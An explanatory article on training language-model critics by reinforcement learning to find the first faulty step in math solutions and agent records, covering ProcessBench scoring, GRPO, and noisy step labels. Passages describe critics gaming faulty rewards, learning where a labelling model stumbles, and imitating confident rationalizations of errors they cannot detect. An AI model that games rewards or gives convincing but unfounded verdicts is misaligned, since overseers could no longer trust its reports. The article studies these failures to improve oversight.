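# Training Critic Models by Reinforcement Learning to Find and Explain Faulty Reasoning Steps

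## What a critic model does and how it is scored

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a problem and a worked solution to it and writes a critique: a text that judges the solution and explains what is wrong with it. The solution normally comes from a second language model, the actor, which in some systems rewrites its work after reading the critique. Most research on critics concerns mathematics, because a solution there falls into steps and a computer can compare the final answer with a known one. Much of the work since 2025 trains critics by reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques, a rule gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. (Reinforcement learning has an older use of the word "critic", for a network that predicts future reward. That network writes no text and is a different thing.)

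### A wrong step and two kinds of critique

A test solution from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 of the solution states that cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 2 cites a symmetry about 180° and uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Step 3 rewrites cos(−28°) as cos 28°. The identity in step 2 is false, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the solution ends in a wrong answer instead of the correct one, 152.

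The critic's verdict is its judgment of whether a solution is right or wrong. The first-error index is the number of the earliest wrong step, here 2, or −1 if every step is right. Researchers settle for the earliest error because later steps can be hard to label. Step 3, for example, uses valid algebra on an incorrect quantity from step 2, so people can reasonably disagree about whether to call it correct. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the error in step 2 by trying θ = 30°, where one side of the identity is positive and the other is its negative.

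Many critiques don't test the steps they judge. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints two critiques of the same solution to another problem, which is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. Step 1 of the solution writes the integers as x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, which add up to 4x + 12. Step 2 sets 4x + 12 = y², rewrites this as 4x = (y − 2)(y + 2) − 8, and concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The paper marks that conclusion as the error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no training as a critic, repeats the step and labels it correct. The trained critic, built on the same model, redoes the algebra. It shows that y must be even, substitutes y = 2k, obtains x = k² − 3, and concludes that y need only be even, so the solution's claim is too strong. It returns index 2 for the faulty step (*DeepCritic*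 numbers steps from 1, whereas ProcessBench starts at 0).

The second critique is the more useful kind because it names a step and gives a reason that a reader can check, but the reason is wrong. The problem requires x to be even, so k² − 3 is even, k is odd, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both always multiples of 4. In the smallest case, 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, y is 6 and the two numbers are 4 and 8. Step 2's claim is true but lacks a justification. The trained critic reached the marked step by overlooking the requirement that x be even, and a reward based only on the step's index would still have given it full credit.

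### Why people want critics

Checking such work by hand is slow even for experts. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, but the annotators hesitated over competition problems, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three annotators agreed. Among the faulty solutions it kept for the hardest problems, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8%.

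Comparing final answers takes much less work, but it misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Proofs have no final answer to compare, so they cannot be checked this way at all. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) describe checking machine-written proofs as a growing bottleneck now that AI systems write long ones, some of them for problems that had been open for years. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot readily check. If a critic reliably identified the first wrong step, a person would have one step to examine instead of thirty.

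### The ProcessBench task and its F1

ProcessBench has become the usual benchmark for locating errors. It holds 3,400 solutions that twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote for problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The critic reads a problem and a solution and must return the first-error index. Annotators counted miscalculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts as errors. They counted a missing justification only if it affected the validity of the solution, so cases like the four even integers remain debatable.

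The score comes from two accuracies. On solutions that contain an error, the critic earns credit only for the exact index; noticing that something is wrong but blaming the next step counts as a miss. On fully correct solutions it earns credit for returning −1. Writing these as $a_{\text{wrong}}$ and $a_{\text{right}}$, the F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{wrong}}\,a_{\text{right}}}{a_{\text{wrong}} + a_{\text{right}}}$$

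A critic with 60% accuracy on wrong solutions and 90% on right ones has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, or 72%, a little below the ordinary average of 75%. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it falls further below the average as the two accuracies move apart. A critic that approves everything has 0% accuracy on wrong solutions and 100% on right ones, so its F1 is 0.

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct passes 96.3% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but locates the error in only 19.0% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 31.7. Although it is a large model built for mathematics, it mostly accepted the solutions it checked. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini passes 91.7% of the correct solutions to the same problems and locates the error in 74.8% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 82.4. A model's overall score is the plain average of its F1 on the four sources.

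*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) notes in a footnote that this score differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. Some later papers compute the usual F1 on the same data, so their scores are not directly comparable with the official ones.

### How much room the benchmark leaves

When ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, o1-mini had the top score, 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Two years later, the top scores are closer together. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with only four billion parameters that scores 85.2. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested several large commercial models on the benchmark, along with a small critic they trained on PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 human step labels.

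| Model | Trained as a critic? | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | no | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after training | yes | 85.2 | Fan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
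| Qwen3-4B, after training on PRM800K | yes | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GPRM-14B | yes | 75.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | no | 74.3 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |

The teams used different prompts and sampling settings, so a gap of a point or two between rows from different papers means little. Still, it is odd that three of the strongest general models of 2026 score within half a point of each other, level with a model that can run on a laptop and below a small model from 2024. If the remaining 15 points measured mathematical skill, the larger models would probably score higher.

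*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ProcessBench by whether they found the exact faulty step, came within one step of it, or merely noticed that the solution contained an error. The open model gpt-oss-120b, taking the majority of eight attempts, was 84.7% accurate at finding the exact step, 90.4% at coming within one step, and 96.2% at noticing an error. About three quarters of its shortfall on the exact step therefore came from choosing the wrong step in solutions where it had noticed an error. Some of these misses are real failures to follow the argument, and some are probably disagreements with the labels, since Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, caution that error locations may be inaccurate on the olympiad problems. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, though o1-mini's score of 87.9 suggests that the labels do not cap scores at 85.

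ProcessBench therefore leaves strong critics little room to improve at noticing errors and only modest room at locating them, and that remaining gap is partly noise. Its solutions also come from models that did not reason at length before answering, and Wu and colleagues think such models make more elementary mistakes. On their own collection of about 2,200 expert-labelled solutions, gpt-oss-120b's exact accuracy falls to 57.9% and its accuracy at noticing an error falls to 75.6%. This set leans towards hard cases because the annotators worked mainly on solutions that an earlier version of the team's critic had difficulty judging. Mistakes are even harder to find in long records of AI agents at work, such as a software agent's session of edits and tests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that the strongest general models find the first mistake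 in only a minority of the long records.

### Scoring a critique by what the actor does with it

Researchers test whether a critique helps repair a solution by giving the critique to the actor, letting it revise, and checking the new answer. The index of the faulty step alone doesn't measure this. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the measures that most of this work shares in some form.

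Suppose an actor solves 60 of 100 problems, a critic comments on all 100 solutions, and the actor revises them. If ten wrong answers become right and four right answers become wrong, the revised accuracy is 66%, a gain of 6 points. Counted over all solutions, the wrong-to-right rate is 10% and the right-to-wrong rate is 4%. The gain is the difference between these two rates, so both should be reported with it. A critic whose comments led to 30 corrections and 24 new errors would show the same gain but be far riskier to deploy.

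Verdict accuracy is a separate measure, the share of solutions that the critic correctly judges to be right or wrong. Xi and colleagues call the underlying ability discriminability and distinguish it from helpfulness, which is how much a critique raises the actor's chance of a correct revision. A critic can give correct verdicts without helping the actor. One that approves all 100 solutions in the example has a verdict accuracy of 60% and spoils no correct ones, but it doesn't help the actor fix the wrong ones. Another critic might correctly judge a solution to be wrong but direct the actor to change a step that was fine.

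Revision measures have flaws too. They usually compare only final answers, so a revision can score as correct while still containing a faulty step. The Omni-MATH figures suggest this is common on hard problems. A critique can also produce a high-scoring revision by giving away the right answer, known as answer leakage, without identifying any fault in the reasoning. The result also depends on the actor as much as on the critic, because every critic looks useless if the actor ignores its advice. Xi and colleagues address this by first training the actor to follow critiques.

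### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

Training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning on example critiques, a stage known as a warm start. For a problem P, a solution S and an example critique C, the training adjusts the critic's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(C \mid P, S)\big]$$

Training on this loss makes each word of the example more probable, given the problem, the solution and the words before it. This teaches the critic the format and habits of a careful critique, but only by imitation. The loss doesn't measure whether the critiques it writes itself are correct, and a critic trained on fluent, correct examples can easily learn to write fluent critiques that are wrong.

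Reinforcement learning supplies the missing signal, and the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath. For one problem and solution the critic writes a group of G critiques, and each receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing each with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

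A critique of the cosine solution earns a reward of 1 for returning index 2 and 0 for anything else. If only the first of four critiques succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful critique then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) The update makes the words of the first critique more likely and the words of the other three less likely. A rarer success has a larger advantage, about 2.65 for one success among eight.

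If all four critiques succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal about which critique to prefer. (Code commonly adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) A critic that never finds a certain kind of error therefore gets no signal from examples of it. This is one reason for the warm start, since reinforcement learning can't favour successful attempts until the critic produces some.

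The update also has brakes. Let ρ be the probability of a word under the updated critic divided by its probability under the version that wrote the critique. GRPO maximises, averaged over the words,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_1,\,1+\varepsilon_2)\,A\big)$$

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use eight critiques per proof and clip ρ to between 0.8 and 1.26. Once a word in a good critique has become 26% more likely, raising its probability further brings no extra gain in that update. A small penalty also keeps the critic from drifting far from its starting model. GRPO needs no value network because it compares each critique with the group's average instead.

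Every word of a critique receives the same advantage, so if a critique guesses the right step but defends it with a bad argument, the update reinforces both the step number and the argument. Sound arguments should lead to the right step more often than unsound ones, so training should favor them over many examples, but only to the extent that the reward depends on whether the argument is sound.

### Origins

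Researchers trained critics before GRPO existed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues paid people to write critiques of machine-written summaries and fine-tuned a single model to answer, criticise and revise. Their largest model improved its answers more when it revised them directly than when it criticised them first, according to *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023). Akyürek and colleagues used separate models as actor and critic. They left GPT-3 unchanged as the actor and trained a critic less than one two-hundredth its size, first on example critiques and then by reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm from which GRPO descends. For summaries and action plans, the reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revised output and a reference text, so the critic learned from the results of its feedback. Across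 summarisation, planning everyday tasks and sorting words alphabetically, it beat other ways of producing critiques by up to 10% in relative terms. Overlap in wording measures quality only loosely, and later work on mathematics could check the final answer instead. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a trained critic for computer code, in 2024.

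## Where the error labels and first training critiques come from

Training a critic takes two kinds of data. Reinforcement learning needs a label for each solution, either the index of the first error or a right-or-wrong verdict, so that a program can score the critic's output. The warm start needs finished critiques for the critic to imitate. Experts can write both by hand, but this is slow, so researchers get much of the data from answer keys, software tests and other language models. Each source introduces its own kind of mistake, which the critic can learn.

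### Human step labels

PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), is the most widely used set of human step labels. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Every other step is negative, so a true statement that rests on a hard-to-check calculation is labelled negative, much like the unjustified claim about four even integers in the previous section. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. In the second phase they stopped at the first negative step, which suits critics that only have to find the earliest error. Yang and colleagues, who train DeepCritic partly on PRM800K, count neutral steps as correct.

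The PRM800K labels are expensive and imperfect. The 800,000 labels cover only about 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong, a figure it takes from the DeepSeekMath paper.

Annotators need a different definition of an error for records of AI agents at work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts a step as wrong if it changes something, was a mistake given the evidence the agent had at the time, and takes the task off every path that could still solve it. Two annotators worked independently, and a third settled disagreements. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on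 which step was the first mistake.

### Final answers and unit tests

Comparing a final answer with an answer key takes almost no effort, but it shows only whether the answer is right, not which step is faulty. Programs that make this comparison rarely accept a wrong answer, but they more often reject a correct one because of its format or notation. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics these programs recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers. A critic trained on the resulting labels is therefore sometimes rewarded for calling a correct solution wrong.

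Code can be checked with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these tests to train CTRL, a code critic. They started with 26,443 competitive-programming problems and kept 18,820 after removing malformed and duplicate ones. A solution counts as correct if it passes every test. The usual mistake is to accept a wrong solution, because a test suite covers only some inputs. When researchers multiplied the number of tests in HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, by 80, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

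### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) showed how to label the steps of a solution using only the known final answer. The method cuts the solution off after a step, has a language model finish it many times, and counts how often the finished versions reach that answer. If most of them do, the step probably did no harm, but if none do, the solution probably went wrong at or before that step.

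Yang and colleagues use a strict version. They had three small Qwen2.5 models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and olympiads, and dropped every problem that the models always solved or never solved. For each wrong solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote N continuations from each step. Let $c_i$ be the number of continuations from step i that reach the correct answer. Step k becomes the first error only if

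$$c_i > \tfrac{N}{2}\ \text{ for every } i<k, \qquad c_i = 0\ \text{ for every } i \ge k$$

In words, every continuation from step k and from all later steps fails, while more than half succeed from every earlier step. If no step meets both conditions, the team discards the solution. *SCAN* (2025) uses a looser rule, common in this work, that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. The table applies both rules to three invented five-step solutions, with eight continuations from each step.

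| Successes after steps 1 to 5 | Strict rule | One-success rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 0, 0, 0 | first error at step 3 | first error at step 3 |
| 8, 3, 0, 0, 0 | discard | first error at step 3 |
| 8, 7, 0, 1, 0 | discard | first error at step 3 |

The strict rule drops both the middle and last rows. In the middle row, three of eight continuations from step 2 succeeded. Step 2 could be correct but followed by hard steps, or it could be wrong and the model sometimes corrects it. In the last row, one continuation from step 4 succeeded, so the solution could still be corrected after step 3.

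An example shows why the strict rule helps. Suppose the model has a 25% chance of succeeding from some step. Eight continuations will all fail with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, and at least five will succeed about 3% of the time. The strict rule therefore discards the step's solution in roughly 87% of cases. The one-success rule labels the step correct in 90% of cases, often because just one or two continuations happened to succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that positive labels based on so few successes affect training like randomly flipped labels.

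Even a clean Monte Carlo label means only that this particular model could no longer reach the answer, so it can miss a false step or mark a correct one as the error. Suppose a solution multiplies 6 by 2 and writes 14. If five of the eight continuations correct the mistake, the false step passes as sound. If the next step adds 5 to get 19 and every continuation from there fails, the label marks that correct addition as the error. Or suppose the problem asks for the sum of the coefficients of (x + 1)²⁰, and the solution plans to list all 21 and add them. The plan is valid, but a small model may make a mistake in each of its eight attempts to carry it out. The rule then marks the plan as the error, even if the solution's real mistake is a bad addition three steps later.

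*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes both problems to the label's dependence on what the sampling model does next. Filtering removes cases where the model's results were mixed, but both examples above could produce a clean pattern of successes followed by failures and so pass the filter.

The labels for solutions with correct final answers have a related weakness. Yang and colleagues label such a solution fully correct only if more than half the continuations from each intermediate step succeed. But if a solution contains an error and still reaches the right answer, the error was probably easy to recover from, so most continuations may recover from it too.

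*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used a language model to judge the steps of 860,000 solutions that already had Monte Carlo labels, and kept only those where both methods placed the error at the same step. About 40% of the solutions remained. Models trained on this smaller set did much better on ProcessBench than models trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. They did about as well as models trained on the judge's labels for the full set, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the judge.

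### How wrong labels affect training

Gupta and Joshi give a simple model of what faulty labels do to reinforcement learning. Let r* be the reward an output deserves, 0 or 1, and r̃ the reward it gets. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a bad output earns 1, and ρ⁻ the chance that a good output earns 0. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

A bad output earns ρ⁺ on average and a good one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The gap between them is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the constant ρ⁺, so J measures how much of the signal is left. If 10% of bad outputs pass and 20% of good ones fail, J is 0.7 and learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0 it favours bad outputs. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor.)

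In critic training, J depends on what the label covers. A wrong verdict label reverses every reward, so correct verdicts earn 0 and incorrect ones earn 1. If 20% of verdict labels are wrong, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. A wrong first-error index also gives correct critiques no reward, but it rewards only the incorrect critiques that name that particular step. If 20% of these labels are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly over nine other possible answers, J is about 0.78. Random mistakes therefore reduce J less when the label is a step number.

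The formula assumes that errors depend only on whether the output deserves reward. Critic training breaks this assumption because every critique in a GRPO group is scored against the same label, so sampling more critiques of a mislabelled solution doesn't average out the error. If all eight critiques name the true error, they all get a reward of 0 and the group has no effect. If one happens to name the incorrectly labelled step, it gets the large advantage that GRPO gives to a rare success.

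Models can often tolerate wrong labels if the errors are random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems, and it still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

More seriously, Monte Carlo mistakes aren't random but cluster on steps that are difficult for the labelling model. The critic can see those steps, so it can earn reward by learning where a 7B model tends to get stuck, which overlaps with finding errors but isn't the same skill. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to trigger a faulty reward matters more than how often the fault occurs. In an extreme case they describe, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy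 on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. A critic trained on Monte Carlo labels should suffer less, because naming the difficult-looking step earns no reward when the label is right and the error is elsewhere.

The closest evidence on systematic mistakes comes from models that solve problems, and it is mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corruption on mathematics and science, but Llama degraded at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward on MATH barely changed however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was learning the wrong ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion using similar labels. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in that study fell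 by 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. None of five newer training algorithms did better than plain GRPO.

The two studies agree that a modest share of wrong labels does modest damage. They disagree about higher rates, perhaps partly because of how many labels were really wrong. When *Noisy Data* built labels from a model's wrong answers, 16.4% of those labels turned out to be correct.

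### Labels that models make themselves

Two recent experiments tried to get step labels from models with little or no outside help and had opposite results. Both trained process reward models, which judge each step but often write no explanation, so the results are more relevant to the labels than to critiques.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested pseudo-labels, which a model assigns to its own training data. They began with a fifth of PRM800K and added three times as many solutions for which they knew only whether the outcome was right. They labelled a step in the added solutions correct if the model gave it at least a 90% chance of being correct, and wrong if the model gave it 10% or less. The resulting model scored 2.1 on ProcessBench, against 56.6 for a model trained on the human labels alone. Applying the outcome label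 to the last step and leaving the earlier steps unlabelled raised the score to 61.5.

An F1 of 2.1 means that the model almost always failed on either the faulty solutions or the correct ones. It still guided a step-by-step search for solutions to MATH problems better than the model trained only on human labels did. The ranking of its scores may have stayed partly right even as the scores drifted to one side of the cutoff. Gan and colleagues also used pseudo-labels from the very start of training, when the model's confident guesses had little basis. Introducing them later might have worked better.

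Rahman and colleagues got better results with a separate, larger model and repeated checks. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked every solution 16 times without access to the correct answer. A majority vote decided whether each step was labeled correct. The team then used one of the 16 checks that matched the vote on every step as a training example. Models fine-tuned on this data scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when the larger model checked each solution only once and 66.4 when it did so with access to the correct answer.

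The difference between 67.5 and 66.4 is small, but it is surprising that the answer didn't help more. Rahman and colleagues think the answer anchored the checker, which approved flawed steps in solutions with correct final answers and rejected sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. They also labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

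Voting removes errors that vary from one check to the next, but it leaves errors that most of the 16 checks share and can even make them look well supported. Rahman and colleagues saw an extreme version of this problem when they rewarded a problem-solving model directly for agreeing with its own majority answer. After 150 training steps, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Their step labels avoided this collapse because the checker stayed fixed while the new model trained. DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's system for writing and checking proofs, also came to rely on repeated automatic checks for its labels.

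### The first training critiques

An error label identifies the wrong step but doesn't show the critic how to argue that the step is wrong. DeepCritic, CTRL and Scout each obtain example arguments from a language model that has help the trained critic won't have.

For DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues start with PRM800K solutions and have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique one step at a time, because it becomes brief and superficial when it handles a whole solution at once. The model then gets its own critique back and either checks the step by another method or looks for flaws in the critique. It makes 16 attempts at this second look, and the team picks one at random from those whose judgment matches the human label. Finally the model merges the two critiques into a single text, with instructions to add pauses and reflective phrases so that it reads as one train of thought. The team keeps a solution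 only if the second judgment is right on every step up to the first error, which leaves about 4,500. Their table compares the first judgments with the human labels:

| Human label of the step | First critique right | First critique wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22,968 | 738 |
| Incorrect | 3,535 | 565 |

The first critique was wrong on 3% of the correct steps and 14% of the incorrect ones. These figures understate the model's error rate because the data excludes solutions on which the second check also failed. The second check overturned the first critique on 1,303 of 27,806 steps, or about 5%, so the new critic trains mostly on examples in which the second check confirms the first critique. Even so, this training stage alone raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 34.1 to 54.1 across six error-finding test sets, four of them from ProcessBench.

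Xie and colleagues use a model to write example critiques for CTRL, and give it a hint based on the results of running the code. If a program fails some tests, the hint includes an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashes, the hint includes the code responsible and the error message. If it fails every test, the hint is to recommend starting over. The critiques must not mention the hint, and the team removes any that do. They then train the critic on the problem, the program and the critique, without the hint, so that it learns to reach the same conclusions from the code alone.

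Fine-tuning improved the critic's judgment more than its advice. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the average of its F1 scores for recognising passing and failing programs (the usual F1, based on precision and recall) rose from 61.2 to 68.6. But the share of problems solved after one revision stayed at 8.4%, the same as when the untrained model criticised its own work. The fine-tuned critic's advice fixed 3.5% of all programs, up from 2.3%, but it also broke 3.0%, up from 1.8%. Only 7.9% were correct to begin with, so it broke more than a third of the correct programs. When the untrained model could see the test results, it reached 11.8% and broke no correct programs.

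*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* introduces Scout, a four-billion-parameter critic for agent records. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the human label for every step and asked it to explain why each step was right or wrong. They reran it until its verdicts matched all the labels, and used 1,904 of the 2,416 resulting examples. Scout learns from these examples to work through a long record in order and give a verdict on each step.

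The Scout paper argues that showing the labels to the model that writes the critiques keeps its reasoning accurate. This does keep the verdicts accurate, but a model that knows the required conclusion can write a plausible argument for it without having found the fault. A critic that imitates such rationalizations learns to sound convincing about errors it can't detect. A wrong label makes this worse, since the model has to argue against a sound step and gets another try whenever it declines.

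DeepCritic's examples have a milder form of the risk. The 72B model is not given the label, but it gets 16 attempts to match it. If it flags a particular faulty step in only one attempt out of ten, there is still about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts will flag it, and that attempt may be a lucky guess backed by a poor argument. CTRL's hints at least contain evidence, because a failing test shows that the program is wrong and often how. But the critic learns to state the diagnosis without the test result that justified it, which may partly explain why it broke so many working programs. All three teams filter their examples by verdict or by wording, and neither filter checks whether the argument is sound.

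## Rewarding the critic for naming the right step

The simplest reward for a critic depends on whether the step it names matches the labeled step. Yang and colleagues train DeepCritic with a location reward of this kind. It works on short mathematical solutions, but long agent records need a reward that gives partial credit. Scout, the small critic for such records, is trained with one.

### DeepCritic's reward

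DeepCritic reads the steps of a solution in order. For each step it writes a critique and a judgment, 1 for correct or −1 for incorrect. It stops at the first step it judges incorrect and returns that step's index. The reward is 1 if this index matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

An example from the paper shows how strict this reward is. The problem asks for the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 of the solution states that multiplying the remainders of 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ gives the remainder of 2ⁿ⁺². DeepCritic marks steps 1 to 3 as correct and step 4 as wrong, so it returns 4. But the rule in step 3 is false. For n = 0, it gives 1 × 2 = 2 as the remainder of 2², when the remainder is 4. If the label is 3, DeepCritic's answer gets no reward, just as if it had approved the whole solution, even though step 4 also contains errors.

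During training, the critic writes eight critiques of each solution for GRPO to compare. Yang and colleagues cap each critique at 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The cap would cut off many critiques of longer solutions, so they also limit the number of steps in the training solutions, which means DeepCritic never trained on long ones.

The team ran this stage twice from the same warm-started model, once on 40,700 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and once on 14,200 solutions with Monte Carlo labels. They tested both resulting models on the four parts of ProcessBench, on PRM800K's own test set and on MR-GSM8K, a set of solutions to grade-school problems. The table gives the average F1 over all six test sets, with two other models of the same size for comparison.

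| Model | Training for finding errors | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 34.1 |
| DeepCritic, warm start only | 4,500 example critiques | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic, automatic labels | warm start, then reinforcement learning | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic, human labels | warm start, then reinforcement learning | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM800K step labels, no written critiques | 59.7 |
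| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 63.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 9 to 13 points to the warm start. The human-labelled run led by 3.6 points, but it also had almost three times as much data, so we can't attribute the whole lead to better labels.

### How much of the gain comes from critic training

DeepSeek made the model in the last row of the table by fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. Nobody trained it to criticise anything, yet it scores 29 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and level with the DeepCritic trained on automatic labels. Learning to reason at length before answering seems to be enough to produce most of DeepCritic's improvement over its starting model. The paper shows a benefit specific to critic training only with human labels, where DeepCritic leads the DeepSeek model by 3.7 points.

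Even that lead shrinks when each model critiques a solution eight times and the majority decides, with DeepCritic averaging 70.5 and the R1-based model 69.9. Voting helps the R1-based model almost twice as much, so part of DeepCritic's advantage on a single attempt may come from greater consistency rather than a better ability to find errors. Yang and colleagues didn't run the most informative experiment, which would have been to train the R1-based model with the same reinforcement learning.

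Written critiques appear to help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on human labels from the same dataset but scores steps without explaining them, trails DeepCritic by 7.4 points. The two started from different Qwen models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written critiques either.

DeepCritic also stressed that its 7B critic beat GPT-4o, which averaged 58.2. Newer models now outscore that critic without any critic training. On the four ProcessBench sets alone, DeepCritic averages 66.3, while Fan and colleagues report 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude Opus 4.7.

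### More errors found, more sound work rejected

The F1 averages hide a change in the critic's behavior. This table splits the ProcessBench results into the share of incorrect solutions in which DeepCritic identified the exact faulty step and the share of correct solutions it approved.

| Test set | Warm start: wrong / right | Automatic labels: wrong / right | Human labels: wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
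| GSM8K | 43.5 / 92.7 | 56.5 / 94.3 | 60.9 / 94.3 |
| MATH | 47.0 / 87.7 | 57.4 / 77.3 | 64.3 / 84.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.8 / 76.7 | 49.8 / 68.4 | 52.3 / 72.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 30.2 / 75.1 | 45.8 / 64.3 | 48.0 / 71.0 |

On grade-school problems, reinforcement learning made DeepCritic better at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions. On the three harder problem sets, it located many more errors but rejected more correct solutions, especially after training on automatic Monte Carlo labels. It may have learned from mistakes in those labels to flag steps that were correct but difficult.

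This trade raises F1 because the accuracy on wrong solutions started so low, but a user might not consider it an improvement. Suppose an actor writes 100 solutions to olympiad problems and 80 are right. At the Omni-MATH rates for human labels, DeepCritic would name the exact faulty step in about 10 of the 20 wrong solutions and reject about 23 of the 80 right ones.

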